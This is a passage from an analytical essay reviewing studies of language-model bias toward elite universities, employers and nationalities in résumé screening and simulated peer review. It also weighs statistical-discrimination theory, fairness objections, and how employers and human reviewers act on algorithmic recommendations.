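*Evaluation of LLMs Biases Towards Elite Universities* (2024), an earlier study by Gupta and Ranjan, found that models suggested elite universities far too often for people in important technology jobs. This could partly reflect how often people write about Harvard and Stanford, so it is weaker evidence than a change in a candidate's score.

*Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues, 2025) tested whether names and colleges change the scores models give résumés. The study used 400 pairs of résumés and job descriptions from 40 occupations, with 80 versions of each pair that varied the name and college. Twelve models rated each match from 1 to 10. Name effects largely disappeared in newer models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, but college effects persisted in some of them. The share of occupations with a college effect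 rose from 20 percent in Llama 3 to 40 percent in Llama 3.1.

These percentages are the shares of occupations that showed an effect, however small. Iso and colleagues used a regression that drops attributes with little influence, and counted an occupation as biased if any college attribute remained. For Llama 3.1, replacing an Ivy League college with a women's college or a historically Black one changed the score by no more than about 0.03 points on average. For GPT-4o, the largest average change was 0.01 points.

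The effects also don't amount to a preference for prestige. Where Llama 3.1 treated historically Black colleges differently from the Ivy League, it slightly favoured the Black colleges, as did the models Karvonen and Marks tested. The women's colleges included Wellesley and Smith, which are also prestigious. The published averages omit the most useful comparison for our question, between the Ivy League and lesser-known colleges such as Eastern Michigan University.

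Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They wrote short cases in ten fields and counted how often the decision changed when they changed one detail, such as replacing MIT with "State University". In hiring, changing a credential altered 10.9 percent of decisions, or about 12 out of 110. Harmless rewording altered about 5 percent, so five or six of the 12 might have changed anyway. The count includes changes in both directions, so it does not show that the more prestigious candidate usually won.

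Basu and Chakraborty conclude that models are more sensitive to prestige than to demographic details. On average, changing a credential altered 5.8 percent of decisions, compared with 2.2 percent for a demographic detail. Much of the difference comes from finance, where changing a credential altered 22.6 percent of decisions. One finance case changed the source of an investment tip from a top analyst at JP Morgan to a retail investor's blog, and a careful person might also trust the analyst more. Without finance, the average for prestige falls to about 4 percent, which is below the rate for harmless rewording. Across all ten fields, changing a credential altered 2 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's decisions, 6 percent of GPT-5.2's and 10 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

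### Affiliations in simulated peer review

Peer review is a cleaner test because the model can read the work itself. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini act as editor and reviewer for ten papers from *PNAS*, a leading science journal. They disguised the papers first, because the model could identify who had written six of them. They then attached invented authors from Harvard, Stanford or one of two much less prestigious public universities, each in the same state as Harvard or Stanford. All four universities are American, so country cannot explain any difference in the model's judgments.

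The simulated editor scored papers from the less prestigious universities about 1.0 percent lower on quality, and the reviewer scored them 0.6 percent lower. The editor marked them down in the physical, biological and social sciences. The effect on decisions was less certain. The reviewer recommended rejecting them about half a percentage point more often, a barely significant difference, and the editor's rejection rate hardly changed. *PNAS* had already published all ten papers, so few were probably borderline. Affiliation might matter more for weaker papers.

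Howell and colleagues had GPT-4.1-nano invent 8,000 CVs for the same authors to test what the model associates with a university's name. The model gave tenure, a permanent academic post, much more often to those at Harvard and Stanford. In reality, tenure is more common at less research-intensive American institutions, so this association can't be defended as accurate.

*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) used more papers and models. Nine models rated 252 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, with authors from eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities. The table shows how often each group of universities got the higher rating for the same accepted paper from some of the models.

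| Model | Highly ranked university | Lower-ranked university | Tie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2 percent | 7.4 percent | 67.4 percent |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.3 percent | 6.2 percent | 78.5 percent |
| Ministral 8B | 4.3 percent | 1.5 percent | 94.2 percent |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7 percent | 1.1 percent | 97.2 percent |

All nine models leaned towards the highly ranked universities, though most comparisons were ties. When papers listed a highly ranked affiliation instead of a lower-ranked one, QwQ-32B scored about five more of the 126 rejected papers above the acceptance threshold and about six fewer of the 126 accepted papers below it.

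#### Is there a larger hidden bias?

Macharla Vasu and colleagues argue that the final ratings conceal a stronger preference. A model assigns a probability to every possible rating before it outputs one, and they used these probabilities to calculate an expected rating:

Expected rating = Σ (rating × probability of that rating)

If a model gives a paper a 70 percent chance of a 6 and a 30 percent chance of a 7, the expected rating is 6.30. If a different affiliation changes the chances to 72 and 28 percent, the expected rating is 6.28. The model outputs a 6 both times, but the first affiliation wins the comparison if expected ratings are used. Highly ranked universities won 68.6 percent of Ministral 8B's comparisons by expected rating, but only 4.3 percent by output rating.

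Most of that increase comes from breaking ties. Highly ranked universities won 74 percent of the few comparisons that Ministral's final ratings decided and 72 percent of those that the expected ratings decided. The preference is about equally consistent in both, but the expected ratings detect much smaller differences. The increase could still matter to someone who ranks papers by expected rating, but it is not evidence that the model's internal preference is stronger than the one in its output.

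The lower-ranked group also included universities in poorer countries, such as the University of Gondar in Ethiopia, and the authors' names matched the university's country. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of prestige from that of nationality. One Gemini review included the comment that an affiliation with the University of Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints", which is a judgement about circumstances as much as reputation.

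### Country effects in interviews and job advice

*Invisible Filters* (Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2025) reports a large gap in scores between Indian and British job seekers. The researchers replaced names and cities in transcripts of recorded interviews with placeholders, then had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash score the transcripts on a five-point scale. The British transcripts scored 0.44 points higher for hireability and 0.83 higher for storytelling, even after they adjusted for features such as sentence length and vocabulary.

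The Indian and British groups gave different interviews, so comparing them does not show how a nationality on a résumé affects its score. All the Indian participants were students aged 18 to 23, while about half of the British group were 30 or older and may have had more work experience to talk about. The British group also spoke English as a first language, and the speech-recognition software may have made more mistakes with Indian accents. When Rao and colleagues changed only the name in 50 Indian transcripts to suggest a different gender, region or caste, they found no robust effect.

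*Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (Forcada Rodríguez, Perez-de-Viñaspre and colleagues, 2025) tested how naming a country affects the jobs that language models suggest. In the prompts, a user asks what jobs a laid-off friend should look for and adds that the friend will otherwise have to return to a certain country. The researchers used 25 countries, three languages and five Llama models. Some models disproportionately suggested service work and other low-prestige jobs for people from countries such as Colombia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Llama 3 Instruct, which is post-trained, spread its suggestions much more evenly than Llama 3 without post-training.

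Post-training may well have reduced the country gap, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. The model without post-training often failed to suggest any job. In English, it averaged about 14 suggestions for each combination of country and job category (7,837 in total), while the post-trained model averaged more than 500. Smaller counts look more uneven by chance. The researchers also treated an equal spread of jobs across countries as the ideal and did not score the jobs by prestige, so their figures measure unevenness more than status.

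### Employers, job titles and hobbies

Human recruiters respond to signs of social class. *Computational Group Selection* (2021) describes research in which elite firms called back applicants who seemed to be upper-class men more often than upper-class women or lower-class applicants of either sex. *Making the Elite* (2022) reports that disparities in hiring by elite firms in India arise mainly in the final interviews, which cover topics such as hobbies, neighbourhood and parents' jobs.

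*Beyond Outcome Gaps* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested similar signals on simulated hiring committees. Several copies of one model played roles such as technical lead and recruiter, assessed a candidate separately, and debated when they disagreed. The researchers varied the standing of the candidate's university and city, as well as hobbies associated with social class. Final hiring rates stayed fairly balanced, but under some committee designs the members used these signals when judging ability or fit.

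Zhao and colleagues report that, across all the signals they tested, signs of unfairness were 2.7 to 4.7 times as strong in the committees' deliberations as in their final decisions. That ratio is hard to interpret because they put very different measures on a common scale and kept only the two largest in each category. Still, a snobbish remark that changed no votes here could change the decision in a closer case.

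Evidence on job titles comes mostly from studies of peer review. Macharla Vasu and colleagues changed a paper's listed author from an undergraduate to a senior principal investigator, the head of a research group. Several models, including GPT-4o-mini, rated the same accepted paper higher under the senior author in more than a quarter of comparisons, and rarely rated it lower. Listing 100 publications in top venues instead of none had a similar effect. A long publication record is evidence about a researcher, but the models had the full paper to judge.

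No published audit appears to change only the prestige of a past employer on an otherwise identical résumé. Researchers could adapt the design of *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026), which separately tests the prestige of a company, an occupation and a credential in court cases. Such tests should allow for the possibility that high status hurts as well as helps. In the human research behind the occupation test, high-status defendants received sentences about eight months longer than low-status ones, perhaps because people expect better of a doctor who steals from patients than of a receptionist who does the same.

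### Hiding the school

An employer can remove the school's name before giving the résumé to a model. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), which describes a system for screening Japanese résumés, dropped the university and faculty as not directly relevant to a résumé's quality. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) removed college names because the name of a historically Black college or a women's college can reveal an applicant's race or gender.

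Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritize, Don't Decide*, made the opposite choice. Their tool, which suggests the order in which academic hiring committees should read applications, removes names but keeps institutions, on the grounds that these help to show whether a candidate is relevant. When they hid the institutions, scores changed about twice as much as when they swapped names, but only by about a point out of 100. Committees would still have had to read the same share of applications to find nearly all the suitable candidates. The institutions on the test CVs were invented, so they had no reputation for the tool to respond to, and hiding a real, prestigious one such as Harvard would probably change scores more.

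Removing a field may not remove all the information in it. *Beyond the Name* (2026) found that models could still partly infer ethnicity from the prose of résumés after such details were removed, though the effect on scores was less than 0.13 points out of 100. A school could similarly remain recognisable from the name of a supervisor or a student society.

Blinding can work with human reviewers. Howell and colleagues cite a randomised trial at a leading economics journal, in which hiding authors' identities lowered acceptance rates for authors at top-ranked institutions. In their own simulation, blinding had the side effect of making GPT-4o-mini recommend rejection 1.7 percentage points more often, so even authors from the less prestigious universities seem to have done better with their names on the paper. That estimate comes from only 500 anonymous reviews, where 1.7 points is eight or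 nine rejections.

Basu and Chakraborty tried a different remedy. The model only filled in a form with facts from the case, and a simple program then made the decision by fixed rules. In hiring, changing a credential no longer altered any decisions. But the method depends on the model filling in the form consistently, which GPT-5.2 did not do. Its rate of altered decisions across all subject areas and types of change rose from 3.7 to 6.2 percent. The employer also has to choose what goes on the form, which still means deciding whether a candidate's school is relevant evidence.

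## When is status fair evidence about a candidate?

An employer who learns that a model scores MIT graduates higher than others might reply that MIT graduates really are better. That reply could rest on any of four claims, each of which needs different support:

1. Most people rank MIT above the other university.
2. MIT's graduates are better, on average, at the job in question.
3. An MIT degree still predicts better work once the employer has considered the rest of the application.
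4. It is fair to prefer the MIT graduate for that reason.

People can agree on a status ranking that is unrelated to the quality an employer wants. *The predictive power of university pedigree on the graduate's performance* (Taras, Gunkel and colleagues, 2021) studied students from 294 universities and found that those from lower-ranked universities were just as motivated and hard-working as those from higher-ranked ones. A recruiter who treats a famous university as a sign of hard work is assuming a difference that the study did not find.

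A real difference may also add nothing to what the employer already knows. Students from the higher-ranked universities had better English on average, but if an employer has an applicant's recent English exam result, the university's name adds little information about their English.

Finally, information can be new and accurate but unfair to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Discrimination* describes a restaurateur who would lose racist customers by hiring people of a certain race. An applicant's race helps predict the restaurant's profits, no matter how good their résumé is, but refusing to hire them for that reason still seems discriminatory.

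A defence of using the ranking to choose between applicants needs all four claims.

### How much weight a school deserves

In the early 1970s, the economists Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow developed theories of statistical discrimination, the use of group averages to judge individuals. An employer can discriminate in this way without disliking anyone.

Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, put Phelps's version into a simple formula. An applicant's test score is their true skill, q, plus a random error, u. The test's reliability, γ, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true skill:

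γ = Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(u))

The best estimate of an applicant's skill is then a weighted average:

Estimate = (1 − γ) × group average + γ × test score

The group average has no effect on the employer's estimate if the test is perfect (γ = 1), but it is the only information the employer has if the test measures nothing (γ = 0).

Suppose graduates of School A are on average 0.3 standard deviations more skilled than graduates of School B, whose average we can set at 0. One graduate of each school scores 1 on a work test with a reliability of 0.8:

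School A: 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.86

School B: 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.80

The two applicants' estimates differ by 0.06, only a fifth of the gap between the schools. School A's graduates score higher on average, so the test scores already reflect most of that gap, but these two applicants scored the same.

The school deserves more weight when the test is weaker. The last column of the table assumes that skill follows a bell curve with the same spread in both schools.

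| Reliability of the test | Difference between the estimates | Chance that the School A graduate is more skilled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.06 | 54 percent |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 56 percent |
| No test | 0.30 | 58 percent |

Even without a test, choosing between two applicants by school would be only a little better than tossing a coin.

A model could have the exact gap between the schools and still give it too much weight. If it added the full 0.3 to the School A graduate's estimate on top of the test result, it would count most of the gap twice. With the right weights, a School B graduate comes out ahead by scoring more than 0.075 higher on the test (0.06 / 0.8). With the full gap added, the graduate would have to score more than 0.375 higher (0.3 / 0.8). School B graduates whose lead fell between those two figures would be the better choice but would be ranked lower. An employer who cared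 only about skill would want to correct this.

#### When the test works better for some groups

Aigner and Cain note that the SAT, an American college admissions test, had been found to predict college grades less reliably for Black students than for white students. Lower reliability hurts a group's strongest members. Suppose two groups have the same average skill, 0, and an applicant from each scores 1.5. If the test's reliability is 0.8 for one group and 0.5 for the other, the estimates of the two applicants' skill are 1.2 and 0.75.

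Low scorers gain from the less reliable test because it pulls estimates of their ability up towards the average. But an employer who hires only the top scorers will hire fewer people from the group whose scores are harder to interpret. A language model might similarly give less weight to Ecuadorian grades than to American ones if it has learned much more about American universities, even if it treats the two countries' students as equally able on average.

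#### When every employer makes the same mistake

Aigner and Cain doubted that employers would underrate a group for long, because competitors who judged the group correctly could gain an advantage by hiring its underpaid workers. They allowed one exception, for cases where all current and potential employers make the same error. Language models may make that exception more important, because employers who screen applicants with the same few models could make the same mistakes.

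### What a university's rank predicts

Taras and colleagues followed 28,339 students in 79 countries for two months as they worked in international online teams on consulting projects for real companies. In an article for the NZ Herald, the researchers report that students performed 1.9 percent better for every 1,000 places higher their university stood in a ranking of more than 30,000, after controlling for age, gender and year of study. Students from a top university did 19 percent better than those from a university of average rank, about 10,000 places lower.

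Applicants for the same job probably come from a much narrower range. If the relationship is the same throughout the ranking, a difference of 200 places would correspond to about 0.4 percent.

Even that may overstate what a university's name adds to an application. Students from higher-ranked universities did better on tests of cognitive ability, had more international experience and wrote better business documents, but employers can test or read about most of these directly. The same students also tended to focus on the task at the expense of relationships with teammates, and some were less friendly and more prone to conflict. The projects were student work, so the figures may not apply to permanent jobs.

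Employers respond to a university's rank. *The Effect of University Attended on Graduates' Labour Market Prospects* (2016) reports a British study in which economics graduates sent CVs to the same firms. Their universities had set the same entry standards, but graduates of the better-ranked ones got more interviews and higher starting salaries. This doesn't show that those graduates do the job better.

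Some of the reward for attending a higher-ranked university seems to fade as careers progress. *University Selectivity, Initial Job Quality, and Longer-Run Salary* (2017) compares graduates with the same SAT scores from universities of similar overall quality but different rank within their region. One year after graduation, high-scoring students earned 12 percent less if their university ranked 35 places lower, but ten years after graduation the difference had disappeared.

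We would expect this fading if employers used the university as a stand-in for ability until they could see a graduate's work. *Discrimination and learning* (Williams, 2015) covers Altonji and Pierret's test of statistical discrimination, which is based on how employers learn about workers over time. But the fading could have another cause, such as graduates with poor first jobs moving to better ones.

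None of these figures apply to previous employers. A famous firm's name might also predict performance, because the firm selected and trained the applicant. But a résumé usually describes what the applicant did there, so the name adds less information. An employer could check whether the name helps by comparing how well hires with similar experience at more and less famous firms later performed. This comparison would be incomplete because it would leave out the applicants the employer rejected.

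### Can models tell good candidates from bad ones?

Status deserves more weight when the screener is worse at judging everything else about a candidate. A model that reads résumés poorly is like an employer with an unreliable test.

Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, compared nine general models with Match Score, a hiring model made by their own company, Eightfold. They used about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024, with names and contact details removed. Their main measure of accuracy, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen successful candidate above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing would give 0.5. The general models scored between 0.74 and 0.77, and Match Score scored 0.85.

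"Successful" here meant that the candidate got an on-site interview, an offer or the job. The AUC therefore measures how well a model predicts employers' decisions, not how well it predicts job performance. Match Score had an advantage at this task because it was trained on hiring data. If the employers favoured famous universities, a model that did the same would look more accurate. *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2020) describes a similar problem with performance reviews. If managers underrate women who do equally good work, an algorithm trained on their reviews will underrate women too.

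Anzenberg and colleagues also compared how often each racial group scored at or above a model's median. They divided the lowest group's rate by the highest group's, so 1 would mean equal rates. Match Score's ratio was 0.957, and the general models' ranged from 0.640 to 0.809. Anzenberg and colleagues attribute the lower ratios to bias in the general models. However, the candidates were real people with different résumés, and the published results do not include each group's actual success rate, so differences in the résumés could explain part of the gap. The comparison does show that the more accurate model can also have the more equal pass rates.

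#### Neutral because it isn't judging

In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) had 13 versions of free chatbots from mid-2025 each score three fictional résumés for three different jobs. The résumés were from a finance manager, a human resources (HR) manager and a call-centre manager. For the HR job, GPT-4o gave the HR manager 83 out of 100, the call-centre manager 61 and the finance manager 24. Grok 3 gave them 92, 92 and 89. Whether the résumé matched the job explained 79 percent of the variation in GPT-4o's scores and none in Grok 3's.

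Webster then wrote two résumés for people from the service industry applying to be a finance director. One was well written but irrelevant, while the other was full of absurdly misused finance terms and mentioned overhearing conversations about working capital. Grok 3 scored the first résumé 15 and the second 92. One of Mistral's models scored them 10 and 89.5. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave both low scores.

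Grok 3 looked almost perfectly fair in an ordinary bias audit because it gave nearly every candidate a score of 92. Changing the name on the finance and HR résumés made no difference to its average scores for any of the six groups tested. The model treated the groups equally but did not assess the candidates, which Webster calls the "Illusion of Neutrality".

The same problem could affect tests of prestige. In the simulated peer reviews, Llama 3.1 70B gave the same paper equal ratings in 97 percent of comparisons between universities. The affiliations may have had no effect, or the ratings may have been too coarse to show one.

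Webster's test covers only three jobs, and passing it shows only minimal competence. Current models are much more capable than those of mid-2025. Neither Webster nor Anzenberg and colleagues tested whether a model gives status the right weight. That would require data on how candidates later performed. Researchers could then compare how much a university's name adds to a prediction of performance with how much it adds to the model's score. Without that data, nobody can tell how much of the 0.3-point advantage that models gave MIT over Guayaquil was justified.

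### Objections that accuracy does not answer

Even if a model gave every school exactly the right weight, a rejected applicant could still object to being judged by the average of other people from the same school.

#### Treating people as individuals

*Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (Beeghly, 2018) examines this objection through a 1965 protest in Philadelphia. Managers at Dewey's, a lunch counter popular with young gay and transgender people, told staff not to serve troublemakers, and staff refused anyone who looked queer. Protesters handed out leaflets asking that people be judged by their behavior. Beeghly points out that their complaint would stand even if these customers were rowdier on average, because a well-behaved customer would still have been turned away for what others did.

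However, a duty to judge people only as individuals would forbid acceptable inferences if taken literally. Beeghly describes a lost child in a grocery store who asks someone in a uniform for help. The child relies on a generalisation about employees and does nothing wrong. Aigner and Cain point out that predicting someone's work from a test score of 80 means relying on how other people with that score have performed, so even a test result is partly information about a group.

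Beeghly concludes that the objection cannot explain all wrongful stereotyping, but may still explain some of it. One plausible version is that an employer should look for evidence about the individual applicant when it is easy to get. An employer who could set a half-hour work test but filters by university instead has chosen to judge applicants by the average for their university.

In his blog post *The Ethics and Etiquette of Statistical Discrimination*, the economist Bryan Caplan suggests a similar norm of giving people a chance when doing so has little downside. He also argues that some people have promised not to use every relevant fact. Professors, for example, could assess students more accurately by combining classroom performance with outside information, but students expect grades based on classroom performance alone. An employer who tells applicants that a work test will decide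 the outcome has made much the same promise.

#### Adding to an earlier injustice

Hellman argues that accurate data can still make an earlier injustice worse. In one example, Aliyah attended a poor school because of an unjust distribution of resources, and now lacks the skills that many employers want. An employer who rejects her is right about her skills, but extends the harm that the school system did. Hellman counts this added harm as a reason against rejecting her, though other reasons can outweigh it.

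An employer might reply that it did not set the school's budget. Hellman agrees that the state is more responsible, but notes that the employer chooses its hiring criteria and how much weight to give them.

The objection is stronger when an employer relies on status instead of skill. Suppose one of Aliyah's classmates learned the skills anyway, but a model marks the classmate down because the school's graduates usually lack them. The employer can't defend that decision by saying the classmate can't do the work.

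Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, thinks Hellman misidentifies the problem. Eidelson's concern is that decisions can reinforce inequality between groups such as races and genders, which is particularly damaging because it feeds stereotypes and concentrates disadvantage in the same families and neighbourhoods. This would be a problem even if an all-knowing employer always picked the people who would do the job best.

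Hellman's and Eidelson's accounts can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a white man lacks skills because the state unjustly underfunded his rural school. Hellman's reason against rejecting him applies, but Eidelson's might not, because rejecting him wouldn't necessarily widen any gap between races or genders.

Neither account requires the employer to falsify its predictions. Eidelson cites the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and co-authors, who advise decision-makers who care about the make-up of the selected group to keep the most accurate estimate and change how they use it, for instance by setting different cut-offs. This suits people who would judge how a ranking is used rather than whether the model knows it. However, the law limits which cut-offs an employer may choose.

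#### Expectations that make themselves true

An accurate generalisation may also be accurate because employers act on it. Eidelson, following Arrow and others, describes how members of a group may stop investing in skills that employers do not expect them to have. For example, suppose a training course costs £1,000 and the job it leads to is worth an extra £10,000:

- Employers trust School A's graduates, so taking the course raises a graduate's chance of getting the job by 20 percentage points. The course is worth £2,000 on average, so it pays to take it.
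- Employers doubt School B's graduates, so taking the course raises their chance by only 5 points. It is worth £500 on average, so it doesn't pay.

School A's graduates take the course and School B's do not, so the employers turn out to be right about who has the skills. Everyone acted sensibly, and the two groups could have started out equally able.

Jussim's conclusion that self-fulfilling prophecies are usually weak is less reassuring for automated screening than for classrooms or offices. A teacher or manager who misjudges someone sees that person again and can correct the mistake. An employer whose model rejects an applicant never sees that person's work, so the employer gets no evidence from it that could be used to correct the model.

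#### The cost of ignoring useful information

Ignoring an accurate signal also lowers the average skill of the people chosen, especially when the other evidence is weak. In the example with School A and School B, an employer who picks at random between two applicants with equal test scores loses 0.03 standard deviations of skill on average, compared with always picking the School A graduate. Without any test, the loss is 0.15. Some of the loss falls on other people. Patients may suffer if a hospital hires a less skilled surgeon, and colleagues may have to correct a new employee's mistakes.

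Ignoring status would also hurt some disadvantaged applicants. For someone from a poor family who won a place at a famous university, the degree may be the best evidence of ability on the résumé. If the employer hides it, expensive internships and polished prose may count for more. The case for ignoring status is therefore strongest when employers have a good alternative, such as a work test that every applicant can take.

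### How the argument changes from case to case

Hellman argues in *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms* that when sex predicts something, courts should ask why. If the likely reason is an earlier injustice, they should presume that the state may not use sex as a predictor. The same question is useful for other traits a model might find on a résumé.

An elite degree predicts performance partly because the university selected able students and taught them well, and these are fair reasons to consider it. The degree may also reflect a family's money. The case for considering it is strongest for a first job, when there is little other evidence, and weakens as the applicant builds a work record. Requiring a credential is harder to defend than giving a small advantage to applicants who have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes an employer who hires only people with a high school diploma, in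 a place where fewer Black people than white people have one. This rule disadvantages Black applicants even if the employer never considers anyone's race.

Employers may also reward elite degrees differently depending on the holder's race. Webster cites an audit by Gaddis in which Black graduates of universities such as Harvard and Stanford got only as many callbacks as White graduates of much less selective ones. If an elite degree is good evidence of ability, employers should give it the same weight for everyone who holds one.

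National origin is much weaker evidence. Beliefs about national character barely correlate with personality scores, and an employer can simply ask the applicant about most of the relevant things that nationality might predict, such as language skills or the right to work. Foreign qualifications may be hard to interpret, but that is a reason to get better evidence, because relying on a national average would be most unfair to the strongest candidates. People have also long used national origin to exclude others from jobs, so a small gain in accuracy is a poor justification for using it.

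A previous job title is more useful because it describes the work. Anzenberg and colleagues prompted the models to compare both past titles and the functions actually performed with the new job. An employer could use the same distinction to separate relevant experience from status, by replacing "bank clerk" and "cleaner" with accurate descriptions of each applicant's duties and having the model score the résumés again. If the clerk's lead over the cleaner disappears, the model had probably been responding to the titles. A title can still carry some information, since "supervisor" shows that an earlier employer trusted the applicant with responsibility.

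A request to estimate a market salary is different, because the answer should reflect what employers pay, including what they pay for prestige. The NZ Herald article reports that graduates of the ten top American colleges averaged $72,160 early in their careers, 47 percent more than the $48,960 averaged by graduates of ten colleges in the City University of New York system. Six years later, the gap was 108 percent. A model that ignored the college would forecast these salaries badly. This gap is consistent with the finding that the effect of regional rank disappears after ten years, because that finding compares students with the same SAT scores, while these averages compare very different students.

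An employer that based its offer on such a forecast could pass on earlier discrimination, as with the lower salary estimates for women. The employer could avoid this by asking the model to estimate pay from the job's duties before showing it any applicants.

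## Do simulated gaps reach real applicants?

In most experiments so far, researchers asked a model about applicants who did not exist, or whose jobs did not depend on the answer. A gap found this way can keep a real person from getting a job only if an employer uses a similar model in a similar way and acts on its output. Many employers use automated screening, and in the largest experiment on the subject, people followed biased recommendations closely. But no published study appears to have tracked real applicants through a hiring process in which a language model responded to the prestige of their schools or past jobs.

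### How employers use automated screening

Surveys find that more than 80 percent of American employers use AI tools in hiring, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90 percent use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. Neither figure shows how many employers use language models, and the second comes from a 2021 report, which predates ChatGPT.

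Employers may also buy software without using its AI. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, which has optional features that compare a résumé with a job posting, measure how well an application matches the posting, or find past applicants who might suit the job. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises court filings in which Workday discusses about 600 employers that rejected or ignored the people suing the company. Only 112 of those employers had switched on one of the disputed features.

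Cost is unlikely to hold employers back. When Anzenberg and colleagues scored real applications, GPT-4o cost about one cent per application.

A person usually has some part in the decision, though in a 2024 survey by Resume Builder, 21 percent of companies said they rejected applicants without human review. Human review may also be brief. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) cites a study in which recruiters for software jobs spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé. The positions that Bommasani and colleagues studied received 2,404 applications on average, and reading them all at that speed would take about 21 hours per position. The researchers treat applicants whom the algorithm does not recommend as effectively rejected. When there are fewer applicants, people overrule the ranking more often, and in one study recruiters shortlisted 18 to 31 percent of the candidates in the bottom half of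 the ranking.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters search a database of over 180,000 CVs and decide for each vacancy whether to look at AI recommendations first. A biased model could do less damage there than in a system that hides low-scoring applicants.

### What people do with a biased recommendation

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether human reviewers correct a model's bias. They analysed 1,526 hiring rounds completed by 528 American adults recruited online. The 16 jobs included high-status ones such as nurse practitioner and low-status ones such as housekeeper.

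In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers dropped rounds in which participants chose him. All the candidates were men whose names and club memberships suggested their race.

The researchers simulated the AI recommendations so they could control the bias. For moderate bias, they copied the rates at which three embedding models had preferred White candidates, or reversed those rates. For severe bias, they recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The table shows the percentage of rounds in which the recommendations, and then the participants' choices, favoured White candidates.

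| Recommendations | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 49.3 | – | 41.4 |
| Neutral | 50.0 | 48.8 | 50.0 | 53.7 |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 73.7 | 75.0 | 76.5 | 70.4 |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100 | 90.4 | 100 | 84.8 |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26.3 | 25.0 | 23.5 | 22.7 |
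| Severe bias against White candidates | 0 | 9.3 | 0 | 13.8 |

Participants copied moderate bias almost exactly and resisted severe bias only a little. This was true in both directions.

The 90 percent figure is easy to misread. Participants had to choose three of the four qualified candidates, so the most they could favour one group was two to one. If p is the share of rounds that favour White candidates, the chances of an interview are:

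White candidate: (1 + p) / 2

Other candidate: (2 − p) / 2

With p at 0.904, a White candidate had a 95 percent chance, compared with 55 percent for an equally qualified candidate from the other group. This very large gap doesn't mean that participants excluded 90 percent of the second group.

People who distrusted the AI were still influenced by it. When its recommendations for high-status jobs were severely biased against White candidates, participants who rated the recommendations as poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates than when they saw no recommendations. Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status before choosing seemed to shift some choices against the stereotype by about 13 points, but no individual comparison was statistically significant.

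The experiment made it easy to follow the AI. The candidates were about equally qualified, so participants could treat its recommendation as a harmless tie-breaker, and each participant saw too few rounds to notice a pattern. Most participants were not professional recruiters, though hiring experience made no detectable difference. The simulated biases were much larger than the gaps of a few points found in most interview audits. Since participants roughly copied the AI's bias, a model with a two-point gap would probably lead to a gap of about two points after human review.

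Evidence from real workplaces is mixed. Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which following algorithms helped employers find better or less conventional applicants. They also cite a 2024 study by Bursell and Roumbanis in which people who used algorithmic recommendations discriminated more than people judging alone. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, which draws on the University of Washington experiment, argues that requiring a human in the loop does not deal with this problem.

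Wilson and colleagues varied the status of the job but not that of the candidate's school or previous employer. Reviewers might accept a model's preference for prestige even more readily than a racial preference, because a degree from MIT sounds like a legitimate reason to choose someone.

### When many employers share a model

An applicant rejected by one snobbish employer can apply to another, but this helps less if both employers use the same model. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a strict cut-off, that a model passes 10 percent of candidates from Guayaquil and 20 percent of equally good candidates from MIT. Each candidate applies to ten employers. The table gives the chance of passing at least one screen.

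| How the employers decide | Guayaquil candidate | MIT candidate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten independent decisions | 65 percent | 89 percent |
| One shared model that gives the same answer each time | 10 percent | 20 percent |

The first row comes from 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> and 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>. Sharing a model hurts both groups and increases the MIT candidate's relative advantage from about 1.4 to 2. Real employers would fall between the two rows because their vacancies and prompts differ.

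Researchers call widespread reliance on the same or similar algorithms an algorithmic monoculture. In 2021, Kleinberg and Raghavan showed mathematically that a monoculture can lower the overall quality of hiring even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than each employer's own judgement. Employers who judge candidates independently make different mistakes, so one may hire a good candidate whom another overlooked.

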